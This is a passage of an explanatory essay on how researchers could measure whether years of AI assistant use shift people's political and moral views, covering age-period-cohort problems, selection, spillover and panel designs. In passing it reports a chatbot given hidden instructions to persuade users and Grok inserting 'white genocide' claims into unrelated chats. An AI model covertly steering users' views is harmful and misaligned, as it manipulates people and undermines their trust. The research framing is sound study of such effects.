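# Measuring whether long-term AI use changes political and moral views

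## Ageing, events, generations and AI use as causes of changing views

Many people use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini every day, sometimes to ask about politics or morality, and years of this might change their views. It is hard to tell whether it does, because views also change as people grow older, as wars and recessions happen, and as new generations replace old ones. A researcher who finds that AI users hold different views in 2028 than they did in 2026 still has to work out why.

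Social scientists group the familiar causes of changing views into ageing, period and cohort effects. An ageing effect is a change that comes from growing older or moving through life stages, as when a renter buys a house at forty and turns against property taxes. A period effect is a change that events or conditions at a given time cause in people of all ages. For example, a terrorist attack might raise support for surveillance among students and pensioners alike. A cohort effect is a lasting difference between people born at different times. People who came of age in a depression, for instance, might favour generous state pensions all their lives, and more than their grandchildren ever do.

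A single survey cannot separate the effects of ageing, events, generation and AI use. Shearer, Lipka and Matsa (2026), in *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results*, report that younger and older adults turned to very different sources for the election results. Younger adults could change their habits as they age, or their generation could keep those habits into old age. Repeating the survey helps researchers tell which. In a repeated cross-section, they put the same questions to a new sample each time, which shows how the population changes but not which people changed. In a panel, they question the same people several times (each round is a wave) and can follow individuals. Even with repeated surveys, the effects of ageing, events and generation are hard to separate, because age is the current year minus the year of birth and so cannot vary while the other two are fixed.

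AI use is another possible cause, and it has its own time variable, time since adoption. This is the current date minus the date a person began using AI.

### The AI effect and three ways of estimating it

The AI effect is the difference between a person's views after using AI assistants and the views that person would have held without them. Nobody can observe those hypothetical views, so researchers have to use the views of other people, or of the same people at an earlier date, as a substitute. Most of the difficulty arises because these substitutes may not match the views the person would have held.

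Researchers usually report effects of this kind in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely views are spread. When views follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people are within one SD of the average. On a seven-point scale with an SD of 1.5 points, a shift of 0.03 SD is 0.045 points. The average would shift that much if about one person in 22 moved a full point and nobody else changed.

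In a hypothetical group of people who start using an assistant in January 2026, the average view on taxation moves 0.20 SD to the left over two years. The researcher sees only this total, which has four causes. Events, such as a recession, account for 0.10 SD and ageing for 0.02. Another 0.05 would have happened anyway because many of these people had just moved to big cities for office jobs, and their new colleagues and neighbours were already pulling them leftward. AI use accounts for the remaining 0.03.

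If she compares the users with themselves two years earlier, she gets 0.20, nearly seven times the true AI effect. If she also follows non-users of the same ages, they show a change of 0.12, because they aged by the same two years and lived through the same events. Subtracting their change from the users' change leaves 0.08. To isolate the true effect of 0.03, she has to randomly choose who receives the assistant, among people who would accept either outcome. Apart from chance differences, people who were about to drift left are then split equally between the groups, so their drift cancels out when she compares them.

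| Part of the change | Users, before and after | Users' change minus non-users' change | Randomised comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 0.10 | cancels | cancels |
| Ageing | 0.02 | cancels | cancels |
| Drift adopters would have shown anyway | 0.05 | 0.05 | cancels |
| AI use | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Estimate | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The 0.05 comes from selection, which means that people who take up AI, or use it more, already differ from those who do not. Selection can affect both people's initial views and how those views are changing. If the users had started 0.30 SD to the left of the non-users, a single survey in 2028 would have shown a gap of 0.38. Subtracting each group's starting point removes the 0.30 but not the drift. A researcher who compares changes is therefore relying on parallel trends, the assumption that users' views would have moved like non-users' views without AI.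 That assumption is false in the example, and a researcher could not tell this from the two-year totals.

In randomised studies, people do not always receive the treatment they were assigned. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some participants a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, these participants differed from the rest by 0.034 SD. This is the assignment effect, the average difference between the randomly assigned groups, whether or not people complied. But the subject often never came up, so assignment raised the share of people who had at least one such persuasive conversation by only 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51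 gives a complier effect of roughly 0.07 SD, which is the effect on people whose exposure changed because of their assignment. This calculation is valid only if the hidden instructions did not change anyone's views except through these conversations.

An effect measured today may also be gone next month. In a side test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot. The chatbot spoke favourably of social media to half of them, which moved their views by 0.168 standard deviations (SD). Three weeks later, the effect was 0.101 SD. Retention, the share of an immediate effect that remains at a later measurement, was about 60%. If the effect fades at a constant rate, its half-life, the time it takes to fall to half its size, would be around four weeks. Two measurements cannot show whether the rate is constant, so this estimate is mainly illustrative.

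### Compared with what?

The invented example did not specify what the non-users did instead of using AI. Some people would never have looked up a tax proposal without an assistant, so the relevant comparison for them is between using AI and not looking it up at all. For people who would otherwise have used a search engine or read a newspaper, the question is whether AI changes views differently from the source it replaced.

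The measured effect of AI use on political views can depend on what it is compared with. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,147 UK residents to research political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. On topics they had researched, participants came to agree more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones, compared with topics they had not researched. The shift was 0.23 in the units of the statistical model, and the chatbot and search groups differed by only 0.02. AI therefore moved these people leftward compared with no research, but made no detectable difference compared with a search engine. However, the data are also compatible with a difference between the groups of up to 0.16, about 70% of the shift. Luettgau and colleagues also point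 out that most search engines now show AI-written summaries, so a comparison with search today would partly compare AI with AI.

A researcher can also compare one assistant with another, as Velez and colleagues did. Everyone in their experiment had an assistant, so any effect an ordinary assistant has on people's views occurred in every group and cancelled out. Their estimate of 0.034 SD is the effect of one hidden instruction and does not measure the effect of long-term AI use itself.

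Differences between assistants matter because companies choose how their products handle politics. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) describes how Anthropic aims for even-handedness in Claude, OpenAI pursues objectivity in ChatGPT, and Google at first restricted what Gemini would answer about the 2024 elections. Each product also changes over time, so someone who has used ChatGPT for three years has used a series of different systems. In September 2025, Metaxa and Engler's monitoring project recorded a rise in how often OpenAI's GPT-5 refused questions about abortion, and a week later the rate was back to normal.

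Finally, AI's effect on a society can differ from its effect on users because of spillover, which is AI's influence on people who do not use it, through other people, media or institutions. Metaxa and Engler cite an analysis of the largest political forum on Reddit, a discussion site, which found wider ideological divisions after ChatGPT's release, along with less toxic language and less hostility between the two sides. If AI caused these changes, its influence reached every reader of the forum, including those who had never used a chatbot, but a before-and-after change on one website is weak evidence that it did. Suppose that AI-written posts and articles move everybody's views by 0.02 SD, and that users' own conversations with AI move them a further 0.03 SD. A randomised comparison would still measure an effect of 0.03 SD, because both groups received the 0.02. If half the population uses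 AI, the society's average view has moved by 0.035 SD.

### Direction, extremity and certainty

So far, "movement" has meant a change in direction, such as left or right, or for or against. Views can also change in extremity, which is their distance from the middle. If two people at 3 and 5 on a seven-point scale move to 2 and 6, both have become more extreme, but their average is still 4. Certainty can also change separately from both direction and extremity. A person can stay at 5 for years while growing much surer of that view, which may affect whether she votes and how easily others could change her mind.

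Researchers define these terms differently, so readers need to check what each study measured. Velez and colleagues measured movement toward the side the chatbot argued, which was the opposite side for anyone who already held a view. Their result shows people moving slightly away from their earlier positions, some to the left and some to the right, and does not imply that the whole sample shifted in either direction. Luettgau and colleagues recorded "extremism change" when a participant crossed the midpoint of the scale. Under that rule, moving from mild to strong support does not count as becoming more extreme, so finding no difference on this measure reveals little about polarisation.

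### Routes of influence

The kind of change to look for depends on how AI might influence people's views. The most discussed route is deliberate persuasion. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, which Velez and colleagues cite as an example of what people fear. A model's ordinary answers may also lean one way unintentionally, because of the text it learned from or the way its developers trained it. Either route would mostly show up in the direction in which views change.

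An assistant that agrees with its users may move them in different directions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a self-described liberal Democrat who asked Claude for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic options in a mayoral primary. She wanted to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt, and Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over a city council member. A Pratt supporter would presumably have received advice suited to a different aim. If assistants tend to adopt the user's starting point, liberals may grow more liberal and conservatives more conservative, and a study that measures only the average change could miss both shifts.

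AI use can also change what news people get. A person who stops reading a newspaper because an assistant answers her questions will hear less about subjects she never thought to ask about. Her views might shift even if every answer she received was accurate and balanced and she never discussed politics with the assistant.

### How many people use AI, and how much of it is political

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, in which about half used chatbots and about a quarter did so daily. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) puts the exact figure for overall use at 49%, up from 33% in 2024, although the growth is approximate because the wording of the question changed. ChatGPT use was higher among adults under 50 (57%) than among those aged 50 and over (28%). According to a study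 that Metaxa and Engler cite, AI language models take up 2.9% of the time people spend online.

Estimates of political use vary with the question. In the February survey, 13% of adults said they used chatbots for getting news. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, based on an August 2025 survey, found that 9% got news this way often or sometimes and another 16% did so rarely. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April poll of 1,000 US adults, found that 56% never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% had done so at least once. Estimates can differ even within one survey. When Luettgau and colleagues questioned 2,499 British adults after the 2024 general election, 9% named chatbots as a source of political information, while a question about what people used chatbots for implied 13%. Caucus AI's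 *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* again shows a difference by age, with 21% of US voters under 35 and 8% of those over 65 saying they would seek election information from chatbots. The polls with broader questions count someone who once asked about a ballot measure as a political user, even though that person may have had little regular exposure.

Companies' own records of AI use don't depend on users' memories. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published in October, analysed 250,000 conversations from one week, which Velez and colleagues date to 21–27 September. About 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Conversations about elections or voting made up 0.51%, and requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up 0.01%, or about 25 conversations in a sample of that size.

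The measured share of political conversations also depends on how they are defined. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used data from April and May 2026 in which each conversation counted only under its main topic. Politics made up about half a percent, level with home furnishing, and just 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. Politics' share rose by about 20% in states that held primaries in May, and far more with the November election. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of conversations were about politics broadly and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide in judicial races and ballot measures, where voters tend to know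 least.

These are shares of conversations on one product, which about one in ten US adults or fewer use. A small share can still add up, since someone who has 20 conversations a week, 5.75% of them political, has about 60 political conversations a year. The average probably combines a few people who talk about politics constantly with many who never do. The counts also leave out most of the conversations that might shape moral views. One in ten adults in the survey by Gottfried and colleagues used chatbots for emotional support, and a conversation about whether to forgive a brother or put a parent in a nursing home will rarely be counted as political.

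### When nearly everyone uses it

Half of American adults do not use chatbots, so researchers can still compare users with non-users, but the non-users are an unusual group. About three-quarters of people aged 65 and over never use chatbots, according to Gottfried and colleagues, and six in ten non-users of all ages give lack of interest as a major reason. If adoption continues, the remaining non-users will be even more unusual.

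Saturation means that nearly everyone uses AI, so few unexposed people remain for comparison. The AI effect then becomes part of the period effect, which is the change that conditions at a given time cause in people of all ages. If everyone in the invented example had adopted an assistant in January 2026, the researcher would see a period effect of 0.13, made up of 0.10 from events and 0.03 from AI. With no non-users left, she couldn't subtract their change to isolate the AI effect. She could still compare heavy users with light ones, or one assistant with another, but only to answer narrower questions. If assistants most affect people who grow up with them, part of the AI effect will look like a cohort effect instead.

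This may be closer than it appears from the chatbot figures. In the same survey, six in ten adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another tenth were not sure whether they had. Some people counted as non-users are therefore already reading AI-written answers. A panel that starts in 2027 can still record the views of many older people before they start using an assistant, but it is too late to do this for most adults under 50.

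## Working out what surveys by age and year can show

Long-running surveys contain decades of answers from people of every age, most of them given before AI assistants existed. The General Social Survey, for example, has collected answers to the same questions from new samples of Americans since 1972. A researcher could search these answers for a change that begins when chatbots appear, but she would first have to separate it from the effects of ageing and of one generation replacing the next, which she cannot do from the survey answers alone.

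### Three slopes, two known sums

Suppose that views change steadily, so that each kind of effect is a slope, or change per year. The age slope is the change in views for each year of age, the period slope is the change for each calendar year, and the cohort slope is the change for each later year of birth. A person's predicted view is then:

constant + (age slope × age) + (period slope × survey year) + (cohort slope × birth year)

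Now add any number k to the age slope, subtract k from the period slope, and add k to the cohort slope. The prediction changes by:

k × (age − survey year + birth year)

Age equals the survey year minus the birth year, so the bracket is always zero and the prediction stays the same. The new slopes fit the answers exactly as well as the old ones, whatever value she picks for k.

Repeated surveys can measure two sums that do not depend on k. A generation gets one year older each calendar year, so its average view changes each year by the age slope plus the period slope. Next year's 40-year-olds were born a year later than this year's, so the average view at age 40 changes each year by the cohort slope plus the period slope.

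Suppose support for government surveillance rises by 0.03 SD a year within each generation and by 0.01 SD a year among people of any given age. One explanation is that ageing raises support by 0.03 a year, events have no effect, and each birth year starts 0.01 higher than the one before. Another is that ageing has no effect, events raise everyone's support by 0.03 a year, and each birth year starts 0.02 lower than the one before. The table compares four groups, with 30-year-olds in 2016 as the starting point.

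| Group | Ageing explanation (0.03, 0, 0.01) | Events explanation (0, 0.03, −0.02) | Predicted support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 in 2016, born 1986 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Aged 50 in 2016, born 1966 | 0.60 from age, −0.20 from birth year | 0.40 from birth year | 0.40 |
| Aged 40 in 2026, born 1986 | 0.30 from age | 0.30 from events | 0.30 |
| Aged 30 in 2026, born 1996 | 0.10 from birth year | 0.30 from events, −0.20 from birth year | 0.10 |

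The predictions match in every row, and would also match for 2036 if the trends continued. But under the first explanation, nothing that happened between 2016 and 2026, including the arrival of AI, had any net effect on support, while under the second, something moved the whole population by 0.30 SD.

Surveying more people would not solve the problem, even if every adult answered every year. Smith (2020), in *Age-Period-Cohort Analysis*, writes that age, period and cohort provide "only two pieces of information, not three". Bell (2020), in *Age Period Cohort analysis*, jokes that a researcher would need a time machine or a technology that changes people's ages. Following the same people over time does not solve the problem either. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, point out that a panel of people born in the same year measures only the sum of the age and period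 slopes.

### Jumps and bends

The problem affects only the straight-line part of each effect. If support for surveillance jumped by 0.20 SD in 2020 at every age and fell back in 2021, no value of k could remove the jump, because changing k only tilts the line. Bell describes a study of twentieth-century mortality that left out the slopes and still found period effects from the two world wars and a cohort effect from the 1919 flu pandemic.

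Researchers can also recover a bend, or change in slope. If the period slope rises by 0.05 SD a year in 2023, adding or subtracting k shifts the slopes before and after 2023 by the same amount, so the rise is still 0.05. Researchers can therefore tell that views began to change differently in 2023, but not whether the slope went from 0 to 0.05 or from −0.03 to 0.02.

The most useful thing to look for in these surveys is therefore a bend in the trend after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, though it would probably be faint. If AI moves each user by 0.03 SD and half of adults use it, the population average moves by 0.015 SD. Chance alone would typically move the average by about 0.026 SD between two surveys of 3,000 people each. Adoption was also gradual, so the effect would have built up over several years, and a gentle curve is hard to tell from a straight line with only a few surveys.

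Curves can also mislead when the slope underneath is unknown. A U-shaped pattern around the age trend could mean that people's survey scores fall and then recover, or that they fall throughout life but more slowly later on. Bell gives an example from his work on mental health in Britain, which was usually thought to decline until midlife and then recover. When he assumed that there was no overall period trend, he found that mental health got worse throughout life.

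### Remedies and their hidden assumptions

Researchers have been trying to get around the problem for half a century. Most often, they leave out one of age, period or cohort, which means assuming that the omitted variable has no effect. Fosse and Winship note that researchers can test part of this assumption, since any jumps and bends in the omitted effect would show up in the data.

Another method, popular in the 1970s and 1980s, is the equality constraint. The researcher assumes that two neighbouring groups, such as people aged 30–34 and 35–39, have the same effect. This breaks the exact link between age, period and cohort, so the software can produce an answer. But suppose the ageing explanation above is true, so that the older group scores 0.15 SD higher because of its age. Making the two groups equal then forces the age slope to zero, which removes the effect of ageing at every age,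 including a rise of 1.8 SD between 20 and 80. The software reports the events explanation instead. Choosing a different pair of groups could give a different answer with an identical fit. Fosse and Winship mention a study of tuberculosis deaths that had theoretical grounds for treating ages 5–9 and 10–14 as equal, but they find that most researchers choose their constraints arbitrarily.

The intrinsic estimator automatically chooses, from all the solutions that fit equally well, the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Applied to the three slopes in the example, this rule gives 0.017 for age, 0.013 for period and −0.003 for cohort. But real effects need not be small. The full method applies the rule to a longer list of coefficients, so its answer also depends on the number of survey years and which group serves as the reference. Its defenders emphasise that it is unbiased,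 which means that its results over repeated samples would average out to the solution it would choose with data on the whole population. That solution may still be far from the true effects.

A less visible problem with multilevel models is that the usual version nearly always produces a cohort slope close to zero. This version fits a curve for age and treats survey years and birth cohorts as random departures from the average. The slope is probably flat because there are more cohorts than survey periods (ten age groups and ten periods make 19 cohorts), so a trend across cohorts counts as more variation, which the fitting procedure penalises. Fosse and Winship ran the model on General Social Survey data about party affiliation, trust and vocabulary, and found a flat cohort trend for all three.

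If the ageing explanation is true, a model that sets the cohort slope to zero gives a period slope of 0.01 SD a year when the real one is zero. Over ten years, it would attribute to events 0.10 SD of change that actually came from generational replacement. Someone looking for an effect of AI could easily mistake this change for one.

Researchers still disagree about whether statistical methods can separate the three effects. *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations*, which uses the General Social Survey, concludes that differences between generations are small compared with differences between ages and survey years. It also claims to be the first study of the subject able to "uniquely identify age, period, and generation effects". To do this, it must have relied on some assumption about the slopes, which readers should find before accepting the result. If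 the assumption pulls the cohort slope towards zero, the estimated generational differences would be small even if the real ones were large.

Researchers can learn more by measuring the things that age, period and cohort stand for. Fosse and Winship describe how Winship and Harding (2008) did this for political alienation, using education, employment, church attendance, the unemployment rate, the Watergate scandal and other factors. Winship and Harding concluded that period effects mattered most. If a researcher measures every route by which at least one of age, period and cohort affects views, she can recover all three effects. To study AI through the period effect, she would therefore need to measure AI use along with inflation, wars, elections, changes in the news and anything else that has shifted opinion since 2022. She can check whether the factors she measured explain the jumps and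 bends, but even if they do, she could have missed something that changes steadily.

### Settling for a range

Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects*, recommend estimating a range instead of a single value. In the surveillance example, if the researcher assumes that ageing does not make people less supportive, the age slope is zero or more. The age and period slopes add up to 0.03, so the period slope is at most 0.03. If she also assumes that later generations are not less supportive than earlier ones, the cohort slope is zero or more. The cohort and period slopes add up to 0.01, so the period slope is at most 0.01. Under both assumptions, events of every kind, including AI, raised support by no more than 0.10 SD over ten years.

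These two assumptions set no lower limit on the period slope. For example, slopes of 0.08 for age, −0.05 for period and 0.06 for cohort satisfy both assumptions and fit the data. If she also rules out a negative period slope, all three ranges become narrow (last row of the table).

| Added assumption | Age slope | Period slope | Cohort slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| No period trend | 0.030 | 0 | 0.010 |
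| Two neighbouring age groups equal | 0 | 0.030 | −0.020 |
| Smallest possible slopes | 0.017 | 0.013 | −0.003 |
| No cohort trend | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0 |
| No negative slopes | 0.020 to 0.030 | 0 to 0.010 | 0 to 0.010 |

Sometimes the data contradict an assumption. Here, the age and period slopes cannot both be negative, because their sum is positive. Bends can narrow the range further. In a study of US homicide, Fosse and Winship assumed that the risk rises through adolescence and falls after young adulthood, which left only narrow ranges for the period and cohort effects. When they also assumed that the period effect did not fall during the crack epidemic of the late 1980s, they had nearly a single answer.

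Political and moral views are harder, because researchers know less about how they change with age. Many people expect ageing to make voters more conservative, but its effect on views about animal welfare or assisted dying is less obvious. Bell also warns that reasonable assumptions can be wrong. For example, medical progress suggests that mortality should not rise from one period or generation to the next, but worsening diets could raise it. Even so, a range with stated assumptions is better than a precise figure with hidden ones, because readers can decide whether to believe it.

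### A real case: same-sex marriage

US opinion on same-sex marriage changed so much that surveys can establish a good deal about it. Lee and Mutz (2018), in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, judge that opinion moved too quickly for generational replacement to be the only cause. Younger Americans were more supportive, so replacement would raise national support, but slowly. If 2% of adults die each year and the young adults who replace them are 40 percentage points more supportive, support rises by 0.8 points a year, or 8 points in a decade.

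The Society Pages' *Same Sex Different Attitudes* describes support rising at roughly the same rate in every generation, with older generations starting from a lower level. A rise within a generation is the age slope plus the period slope, so ageing could in principle have caused it, but the timing makes this unlikely. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes*, treat 1973–1991 as the years before the rapid increase. People were ageing in those years too, so steady ageing cannot explain why change later sped up. This bend in the trend points to a period effect.

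The surveys do not show what caused that period effect. In a Pew poll from March 2013, about a third of the people who had changed their minds said it was because they knew someone gay. A quarter said they had grown older, become more open or thought about the issue more. People do not always know why their views changed, and court rulings and television could have influenced them without their noticing. Lee and Mutz tested three possible causes using a panel survey that ran from 2008 to 2016.

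### If the young are easier to influence

The period effect on views of same-sex marriage seems to have been about as strong in old generations as in young ones. In *Moving a Mountain*, Rosenfeld treats the speed of that change as unusual, because most people's core political attitudes settle during the transition to adulthood and then remain fairly stable. According to the impressionable-years hypothesis, people are most open to political influence in late adolescence and early adulthood, and what they absorb then tends to last. The sociologist Karl Mannheim similarly argued in the 1920s that each generation carries the values of its youth until death.

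American women gained the vote nationally in 1920. Smith describes a study of elections from 1952 to 1988, which found that the longer a woman had lived without the vote, the less likely she was to use it decades later, compared with men of her own generation. Women who were too young in 1920 to have been aware of the ban, or were born afterwards, voted as often as men. The comparison with men makes this convincing because men and women born in the same year are always the same age in the same election, so any effects of age, period and cohort that the two sexes share cancel out. However, this is evidence about the habit of voting, and opinions may not last as well.

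The hypothesis matters here because young adults were the first to take up AI. Suppose using AI between the ages of 18 and 25 permanently moves people's views by 0.10 SD, and using it at older ages has no effect. If everyone in that age group used AI from 2024 onwards, the average adult view would move by about 0.013 SD in the first year, since they are roughly an eighth of adults. By 2044, everyone aged 18 to 45 would have used AI at the impressionable age, and the average would have moved by about 0.044 SD. A study that ended in 2027 would miss most of this change.

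In the surveys, such an influence would look like a cohort effect, with a bend among people born around 2000. Researchers could estimate the bend, but they would struggle to attribute it to AI, because someone born in 2005 was also 15 when the pandemic closed schools and grew up with TikTok. If young people are more impressionable, they will also respond more strongly to wars, recessions and elections. Faster change in their views than in older people's is therefore weaker evidence for the influence of something the young use more, such as AI.

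### From a period effect to a cause

Even if a researcher knew that the period slope was exactly 0.01 SD a year, she would not know how much of it was due to AI. AI could have contributed the full 0.01, or it could have contributed 0.03 while other events contributed −0.02. To attribute a period effect to one cause, she would need groups with different levels of exposure to that cause.

*Is the Internet Causing Political Polarization?* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2017) compared age groups over time to test whether the internet and social media explained the rise in polarisation among Americans since the 1990s, as many commentators claimed. If so, polarisation should have risen most among the heaviest users. In 2012, 80% of adults aged 18–39 used social media, compared with less than 20% of those aged 75 and over.

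The three economists used a long-running face-to-face election survey to calculate nine measures of polarisation drawn from earlier research. The measures included how much warmer people felt towards their own party than the other one, and how often they voted for the same party for president and Congress. The economists divided each measure by its 1996 level and averaged the results into an index. The index rose by 0.18 overall from 1996 to 2012, but it rose much more among older people.

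| Age group | Rise in index, 1996–2012 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 65 and over | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| 75 and over | 0.38 | 0.16 |

The gap of 0.27 between the 18–39 and 65-and-over groups is unlikely to be due to chance, because its standard error, the typical size of chance error in an estimate, is 0.11. Eight of the nine measures rose more among people over 75 than among young people. The index had also grown almost as fast in the decades before the internet.

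The people in an age group in 1996 are not the same people as in 2012, so each rise combines period and cohort effects. Boxell and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis by birth cohort, and the oldest again polarised most. They also compared people by internet use predicted from age, sex, race, education and region, and found that polarisation rose more slowly in the group most likely to be online. *A note on internet use and the 2016 U.S. presidential election outcome*, by the same economists, explains that predicted use has an advantage over actual use because the kinds of people who use the internet change over time, so a trend among actual users partly reflects who has joined. When Boxell and colleagues compared people with and without internet access, polarisation rose in parallel in both groups.

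A later version of the study added the 2016 election and used eight measures. In a summary for the Cato Institute (2017), the economists report that the index rose by 28% over 20 years and that the rise was twice as large among over-65s as among young adults. In the earlier version, the rise among over-65s was about six times as large. Both versions found a larger rise among over-65s, but how much larger depends on the years and measures chosen.

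These results count against the simplest explanation, that people polarise because of their own time online, and to a similar degree at all ages. Polarization Research Lab's *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization*, a critique of the later version, reports that rising internet use could account for at most 17% of the increase under the economists' statistical model. It also notes that averaging the measures hides differences between them, since straight-ticket voting and consistency across issues rose more in the groups with higher predicted internet use. The study also could not distinguish people who check the weather online from people who spend hours a day in political forums.

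Spillover can hide more of the internet's effect when surveys compare young and old people. Older people can polarise without ever going online if young people polarised by social media influence their parents, or if politicians and television channels become more extreme in response to what happens online. Suppose that using social media raises a person's polarisation by 0.05 and that these indirect routes raise everyone's by 0.15. If 80% of the young and 20% of the old use it, average polarisation rises by 0.19 among the young and 0.16 among the old. The difference between them is only 0.03, although the internet has caused a rise about as large as the whole national increase.

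This example does not reproduce the real pattern, in which older people polarised far more than younger people. For that to happen, something else would have had to increase polarisation among older people or limit it among younger people. The internet might also affect older users more strongly than younger ones. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro accept that such explanations are possible, but argue that the spillovers or differences would have to be very large for the internet to be the main cause. In Brown University's account of the study, *Web use does not account for the rapid growth in political polarization* (2017), they do not rule out a smaller role. Studies that isolate the internet's effect more directly have since found that it increases polarisation in established democracies, according to *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*. The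 two findings are compatible, since the internet can increase polarisation without being the main cause of a national trend.

The same comparison would be much weaker for AI. In the US, ChatGPT use is only 29 percentage points higher among adults under 50 than among older adults. If ChatGPT moves each user's views by 0.03 SD, the younger group should move about 0.009 SD further than the older one. With 1,000 people from each age group in each of two surveys, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.06 SD. The surveys would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if ChatGPT moved each user's views by around 0.6 SD, more than three times the effect Velez and colleagues measured immediately after a persuasive conversation.

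## Following the same people over several years

A panel shows who changed and by how much. It still cannot separate the effects of ageing from those of events, but a researcher studying AI does not need to. She can compare users with non-users born in the same year, as in the invented example about taxation. Subtracting the change in non-users' views from the change in users' views removes both effects, however much each contributed.

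Researchers call this comparison difference-in-differences. For two waves, the estimate is calculated from average views:

(users in 2028 − users in 2026) − (non-users in 2028 − non-users in 2026)

Birth year matters because views may change faster at 25 than at 60, and AI users are younger on average.

### When users would have changed differently anyway

The estimate equals the AI effect only if the two groups' views would have changed by the same amount without AI. This condition, called parallel trends, can hold even if the groups start out with different views. For example, Bloom and Makridis (2026) found in *The Politics of AI* that 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at work at least weekly in late 2025. The gap disappeared when they compared workers with similar education, industries and occupations. Users therefore start out further left on average. The estimate is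 biased if whatever leads people to use AI also changes how their views respond to events or to stages of life.

Education might affect both whether people use AI and how much their views change. For *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions*, Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12,224 US residents in two waves a year apart. They found higher use of these models among graduates, people who lean Democratic and those more open to new experiences. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, which covers 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries, finds that change within individuals is less common among US college graduates than among other adults. Non-graduates may therefore be a poor guide to how graduates' views would have changed without AI.

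Interest in politics could also bias the estimate. The Reuters Institute reports that 16% of very left-wing people and 15% of very right-wing people use chatbots for news. Use is higher at these extremes partly because people there follow the news more closely. Suppose an election shifts the views of people who follow the news closely by 0.10 SD and everyone else's by 0.04, and that 60% of AI users but only 30% of non-users follow it closely. The election then shifts users by an average of 0.076 SD and non-users by 0.058, a difference of 0.018. If the true effect of AI use is 0.03 SD, comparing the two groups will give an estimate of 0.048.

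People may also take up AI just as their lives are changing. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes Finnish research that compared Reddit posts by users of Replika, a companion chatbot, with posts by similar people who did not use it. The users' posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. But many of the 18 users the researchers interviewed had turned to AI during a period of loneliness or grief, or when a relationship was breaking down, and those troubles could explain the difference. Similarly, a student who starts using an assistant in her first term at university also meets new friends and teachers, who could change her political views.

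A researcher can match each user with a non-user of similar age, education, job and interest in news. Matching accounts only for characteristics she has measured, and surveys rarely record why someone started using AI in a particular month.

### Time since adoption

The effect of AI use may grow or fade over time, so a researcher will want to estimate it separately for each year since adoption. This brings back the age-period-cohort problem, because time since adoption equals the current date minus the adoption date.

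| | Ageing and generations | AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Grows by one each year | Age | Time since adoption |
| Same for everyone | Survey year | Current date |
| Fixed for each person | Birth year | Adoption date |
| Always zero | Age − survey year + birth year | Time since adoption − current date + adoption date |

As with age, period and cohort, many different combinations of slopes therefore fit the data equally well. Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess prove in *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2023) that this happens whenever everyone in the data eventually adopts and the researcher allows for effects both before and after adoption. Again, researchers can still estimate departures from a straight line, but not the slope itself. Statistical software may hide the problem by arbitrarily dropping one of the variables, which adds an arbitrary slope to the results.

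Suppose one group starts using AI in 2024 and another in 2026, and both move left by 0.03 SD every year from 2023 to 2027. AI may have no effect, with everyone drifting left anyway. The data could also be explained equally well by AI moving people left by 0.03 SD a year, both before and after they adopt it, with no general drift. But this second explanation implies that AI was already changing the 2026 group's views in 2023, three years before they first used it.

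If the researcher rules out effects before adoption, the second explanation fails. The later group's movement up to 2026 must then be drift, and she can subtract it from the earlier group's movement. She can't separate the effects of age, period and cohort in a similar way, because people can't be surveyed before they are born.

The assumption that AI does not affect people's views before they start using chatbots is plausible but not certain. Someone who has never used a chatbot may already read AI summaries in search results or hear arguments that her friends got from an assistant. Her answers from before she started using one would then include part of AI's effect.

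Even if the assumption holds, the comparison ends when the last person adopts. In the example, the later group shows what would have happened without AI only until 2026, so the researcher can estimate the earlier group's effect in 2024 and 2025, but not the effect of two or more years of use. Borusyak and colleagues prove that when everyone eventually adopts, the data cannot identify effects after a period as long as the gap between the first and last adoption dates, or longer, unless the researcher makes further assumptions about the effects. If the first people in a panel adopted in early 2023 and the last will adopt in early 2028, the panel cannot show the effect of five years of use without such assumptions, even if it runs until 2040.

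### Comparing people who start at different times

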